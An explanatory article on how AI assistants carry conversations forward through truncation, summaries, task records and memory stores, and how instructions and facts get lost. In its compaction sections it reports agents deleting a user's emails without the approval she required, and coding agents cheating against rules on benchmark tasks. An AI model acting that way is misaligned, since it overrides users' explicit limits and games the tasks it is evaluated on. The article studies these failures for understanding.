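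In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) point out that experts may simplify a question to save time, while novices may use technical terms they don't fully understand. They collected 1,270 questions from 40 students, who rated their own expertise on each question from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). Four existing methods that infer expertise from text or user profiles were wrong by 1.16 to 1.35 levels on average. Always guessing "novice" would have been wrong by only about 0.95 levels, because just over half of the questions came from self-rated novices.

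Giving GPT-4.1 ten earlier questions from the same student, along with the student's own ratings, greatly reduced the average error of its inference, to 0.49. Adding data on how the student typed lowered the error to 0.40, so most of the improvement came from what the student had said about earlier questions. Getting the level right is worth some effort, since students' satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when replies matched their self-rated expertise.

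Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, found that a model can judge a user's expertise differently each time it reads the same text. They showed GPT-4o each question five times and asked how expert the user was, with "unknown" as an option. Agreement among its judgments scored 41 on one set of questions and 31 on another, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The study asked for explicit judgments, so GPT-4o's ordinary replies may vary less. But if a reply opens with "Since you're new to chemistry", that guess becomes part of the context for every later turn.

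Some of this variation is reasonable, because one question gives little evidence about the person who asked it. A change from one question to the next can also be correct. Cao and Huang give the example of a doctoral student in computer science who is a novice in physics. An assistant that fixed the user's level once would serve this student badly. In their method, the assistant asks the user about the topic before answering. In tests, this took an average of 1.2 questions and made the estimates of expertise nearly three times as accurate.

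The chemist can also solve most of the problem by starting with "I'm a chemist, and this is for a student handout." The model then doesn't have to guess the user's profession. The experiments with introductions suggest that a trait stated this way will usually remain decodable, though the replies may not always reflect it.

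## Summaries, notes and memory stores as substitutes for state

If a user writes "I'm a chemist, and this is for a student handout," the assistant can use that information only while the sentence stays in the context. In a long chat the software may remove it, and a new chat starts without it. Chat products therefore keep written records and put some of them back into the context. AI Engineer's *agent memory* explains that this changes the model's input but not its weights. How useful the records are depends on who writes them, when the model receives them and what they leave out.

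### Five ways to carry a conversation forward

The simplest method is truncation. When the context is full, the software removes the oldest messages without replacing them, and the model never receives them again. *Beyond Compaction*, a 2026 paper on managing long contexts, warns that truncation happens silently and can remove information that later decisions depend on.

Compaction replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most coding agents do this when the context is 90% to 95% full. The software asks the model to summarize the work so far, then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The model receives this summary with every request until the next compaction, when it writes a new summary based partly on the old one. Some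 systems first delete long tool results, which the model can often obtain again. In an example from Anthropic, the software starts deleting at 30,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction about what the rest of the session will need. A summary therefore loses whatever its writer did not expect to matter, and its wording can make a tentative idea look settled. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. Much of the reasoning in the resulting summaries had no source in the agent's tool results. After compaction, the agent could not tell a plan it had made up from an established fact, because the conversation that showed the difference was gone.

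A task record is a structured list of requirements, decisions and open questions. The assistant or a separate model call rewrites it after every turn, and the software inserts it into the next prompt. The private notes that helped models play Hangman worked this way. The record loses anything that doesn't fit the list, and a wrong entry can carry over from one version to the next.

Coding agents also keep notes in files. The model writes them unprompted or because its instructions require it, and their contents return to the context only when it opens the file. *LEDGER* (2026) gives examples of facts worth keeping between sessions, such as which database a service uses and who is on call. A file preserves its text exactly, but the model may have no reason to open it.

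The last method is retrieval from a store of past conversations or of facts extracted from them. Mem0, one of the memory systems that failed at Hangman, works roughly as follows, according to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026):

1. A language model extracts facts from each new pair of messages.
2. A second model call compares each fact with similar ones in the store and decides whether to add, update or delete an entry.
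3. When the user later asks something, the software searches the store and puts the best matches into the context.

The search usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If *q* is the embedding of the user's message and *m* that of a stored memory, a common measure of how well they match is

similarity(*q*, *m*) = *q* · *m* / (|*q*| |*m*|).

The formula contains no date, so a fact that stopped being true last year can score as high as its replacement.

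MemGPT, an early system from 2023, let the model move text between its context and outside storage by calling functions. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) lists it, under its later name Letta, as one of several designs that let an agent manage its own memory. Many assistants now search their records with a tool call.

### A decision and its reversal

An invented example shows how these losses differ. A user spends 30 turns planning a neighbourhood cookbook with an assistant:

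- In turn 2, the user writes, "Don't order anything until I've approved it."
- In turn 6, the user writes, "Let's print the book in colour so the photos look good."
- In turn 9, the user mentions that a local bakery might sponsor a few pages.
- In turn 21, after seeing a quote, the user writes, "That's way over budget. Black and white, then."
- In turn 30, the user writes, "Now sort out the printing."

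Suppose the model receives only the last eight turns, 23 to 30, under truncation, and a summary written after turn 25 followed by turns 26 to 30 under compaction. The summary reads, "The user is making a cookbook with 60 recipes. It will be in black and white. Next step: arrange printing." The task record reads, "Printing: black and white (replaced colour in turn 21, over budget). Rule: the user must approve every order. Recipes: 60, all edited."

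| What the model could use in turn 30 | Last eight turns | Summary | Task record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book will be in black and white | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user first chose colour but found it too expensive | No | No | Yes |
| The user must approve every order | No | No | Yes |
| A bakery might sponsor some pages | No | No | No |

In every case, the user can scroll up and read all 30 turns. After truncation, the model may assume colour because the book has photos. With the summary, it will choose black and white but may place an order without permission. With the task record, it should choose black and white and get permission before ordering, though it can't suggest asking the bakery to pay for colour. Either the summary or the record could keep or lose the approval rule, depending on how well it was written.

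The result also depends on the size of the window and when compaction happens. If the window had held ten turns instead of eight, truncation would have kept the reversal and removed the original decision. If compaction had happened after turn 15, the summary would have recorded that the book was to be in colour, and the model would have had to recognize that turn 21 replaced this.

Retrieval could fail differently. The request to "sort out the printing" resembles "Let's print the book in colour" more than it resembles "That's way over budget", so a search that returns only one message may well return the outdated decision. *The agent that remembers what you took back* (Pan, 2026) describes an assistant that similarly finds a user's old preference for an anniversary dinner because it matches the request slightly better than the correction does.

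### What ChatGPT and Claude remember

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the model saved during chats, usually when the user asked it to. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, compares this to dealing with a person who jots down a few things and forgets the rest. The notes also went out of date. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which writes memories from the user's chats. The 2026 version revises these memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

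ChatGPT can also draw on custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It does not keep every detail of every conversation or search the history for every reply, so information a user gives it in March may not reach the model in April.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take this into account in the next conversation. An older version, which some business customers still have, instead writes one summary of the user's chats and updates it every 24 hours. Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion unless the user opts in. On paid plans, it can also search past chats when the user asks about them, and the search appears in the conversation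 as a tool call.

On paid plans with code execution enabled, Claude summarizes earlier messages in a long chat when the context is nearly full, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. The full history remains stored so that Claude can refer to it. Anthropic's developer guide also mentions removing the oldest messages first, so what happens to a long chat may depend on the user's plan and settings.

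### The advertised window and the one a chat receives

A chat product may supply much less context than the model's advertised window. The GPT-5.6 models accept 1,050,000 tokens through OpenAI's API. In September 2026, ChatGPT's free plan gave its fast models 27,000, according to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*, which takes its figures from OpenAI's plan table. By Willison's ratio, 27,000 tokens is about 20,000 words, which must include the reply.

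A company can also give the same model different context windows in different products. Anthropic does this with Claude Opus 4.6 in its chat app, its coding agent Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks. Google sets the Gemini app's window according to the user's subscription.

| Product | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, fast models: Free / Plus / Pro | 27,000 / 54,000 / 128,000 |
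| ChatGPT, reasoning models: Plus / Pro | 256,000 / 400,000 |
| Gemini app: no plan / AI Plus / AI Pro and Ultra | 32,000 / 128,000 / 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6: Cowork / chat / Claude Code | 200,000 / 500,000 / 1 million |

These limits change often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, its guide from December 2026, no longer gives any context sizes.

Google warns that Gemini's replies may not take all of the content into account when it exceeds the context window, but its help page doesn't explain what the app removes. In June, *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reported complaints from subscribers who had been promised a million tokens. One user estimated that Gemini could read a huge file in the first message but kept only about 16,000 tokens of the conversation that followed. Nobody had measured this properly, and Google had not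 responded. The complaint is plausible because a product can treat files and earlier messages differently, but a model can also neglect an early instruction that is still in its context.

### How well work survives compaction

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on three benchmarks in which coding agents work for hours to reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs from scratch or train small language models. The researchers triggered compaction at points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, this made no measurable difference to the scores, even though the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest setting. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse when it compacted often. It scored 0.38 out of 1 on reproducing research papers at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more.

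None of the four alternatives tested was better than having the model summarize its own work. Saving the whole history to a file that the agent could open later did not help either, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on research papers fell to about 0.24. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Opus 4.6 was not clearly affected, but GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.16, to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell by more than half, to 0.18.

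The researchers attribute the stable scores partly to the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes and the agent's work is on disk. The agent can therefore recover most of what a summary omits by reading its own files, but it cannot recover a rule that was only in the conversation. When rebuilding a program, agents had to follow three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The missing rules did not explain why agents started cheating, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

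In 44 real coding sessions, summaries preserved 81% of the 269 constraints that users stated. They omitted only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. Summaries often omit rules like the one about approving the cookbook order.

### Emails deleted after a summary

Losing such a rule can do damage. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that the personal assistant OpenClaw had started deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, adding "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails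 after compaction when the user sent a message such as "continue".

The summary included the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it included it (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the loss of the instruction caused much of the harm but not all of it.

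In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions like this into conversations of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries and other shortened versions kept 17% of them on average. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the instructions from the first message. The 17% is far below the 81% of Salle and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues added instructions that had little to do with the surrounding conversation, mostly used small open-weight models to write the summaries, and did not count descriptions of the task itself. Those descriptions were the largest group in the real sessions and the easiest to preserve. The 81% is probably closer to what users of good coding agents experience, though passing remarks in long chats may be lost much more often.

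Wang and colleagues also found that summaries of shorter conversations kept more. On one set of conversations, retention was around 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversations got longer. This supports compacting early, and *Slipstream* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends starting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work. But each compaction is another chance to lose a rule, so the best interval is unclear.

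A separate record worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages and copied any standing instruction into a list, which the software attached to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions. When a model had to choose between two possible actions, the list raised the share of permitted choices from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. But because the list only grows, something must still remove or override the old entry if the user later gives the assistant permission to delete the emails.

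### Whether long-term memory improves answers

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results of OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's memory. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, correct recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. Accuracy on questions whose answers depend on the passage of time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, so the newer version still got about a quarter of them wrong.

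Independent results on memory systems are mixed. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the benefit depended on the model. GPT-5.5 gained the most, while no memory system reliably helped Gemini 3.5 Flash. LoCoMo, a common benchmark for conversational memory, draws its 1,540 standard questions from only ten long conversations, according to *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026).

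Memory can make answers worse when facts change. *MemShift* (2026) compared two memory systems, LightRAG and Cognee, with no memory store. On facts that had stayed the same, LightRAG raised scores by 6 to 16 percentage points and Cognee by 20 to 26, depending on the set-up. On facts that had been updated, LightRAG lowered scores by 6 to 26 points and Cognee by 2 to 16, though Cognee's smaller losses could be due to chance. An outdated record puts a specific wrong answer in the model's context, when without any record the model would have to ask, guess or admit that it doesn't know.

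A system can replace old facts instead of storing new ones beside them. But if it also deletes the original messages, nobody can later correct a fact that it extracted wrongly. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model reviews the five stored facts nearest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. The model deleted facts about other people or things that the new information did not affect, so a search no longer found any version of 13.3% of the facts tested.

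Merging facts into longer entries can also make answers less accurate. In another StaleBench test, a larger model combined facts into short biographies, such as a motorcycle racer's teams from 2000 to 2021. Answers based on these were correct 61.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a smaller model's shorter entries. Some of the wrong answers may be harmless, because the biographies continued past the period in question and the answer could be true today. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) found a related loss in Mem0 and another system that rewrites conversations into entries. Both left out more relevant facts when they had to process longer sessions at once.

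A better design keeps old facts but records when they stopped being true. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, for example (cookbook, printing, colour). When (cookbook, printing, black and white) arrives, an ordinary program marks the old value as expired without calling a language model. This handles stated changes well if the system extracts both facts in the same form. It would not by itself detect that a new lease in Portland means the user has left Seattle.

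Even a correct record may not affect the reply. *Know It, Act on It* describes an agent that can state a user's pollen allergy when asked but ignores it when planning a spring outing. Linking a record to its source does not guarantee correct use either. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), models that could check only a few sources often relied on a stored rule without finding out that someone had since withdrawn it.

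### Written records and the appearance of continuity

Anthropic writes that memory turns Claude "from a stateless chat interface into a knowledgeable collaborator". One objection is that this describes how the product appears better than how it works. The network is still stateless, and a new call reads notes about events that left no other trace in it. The user sees an unbroken conversation, while the model may have received three sentences in place of the first 25 turns. A person who forgets part of a meeting often notices the gap, but a model has only the summary and, as *Beyond Compaction* points out, can't detect the summary's errors from the compacted context alone.

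The opposite view is that written records are a legitimate form of memory. A doctor who has never met a patient can continue a colleague's treatment from the notes, and few people would call that continuity false. Records are also easy to read, correct and delete, whereas researchers still dispute what their probes find in activations. Willison praised an earlier version of Claude's memory because its visible searches showed exactly when the model was using past chats.

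Products with memory don't always make stored information easy to inspect or delete. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary is a high-level view that may omit details the model can use, and the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memories made from it, so a user who wants to remove a fact may have to delete it in several places.

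The case for calling written records memory is stronger, as long as users know what the records contain. Users get the false impression when they can still see a message and reasonably assume that the model can too. Pi, a coding agent, begins each compacted context with a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier history. A chat product could show the user the same notice and the summary at the point where the replacement happened, and let the user add the missing rule about approving orders.
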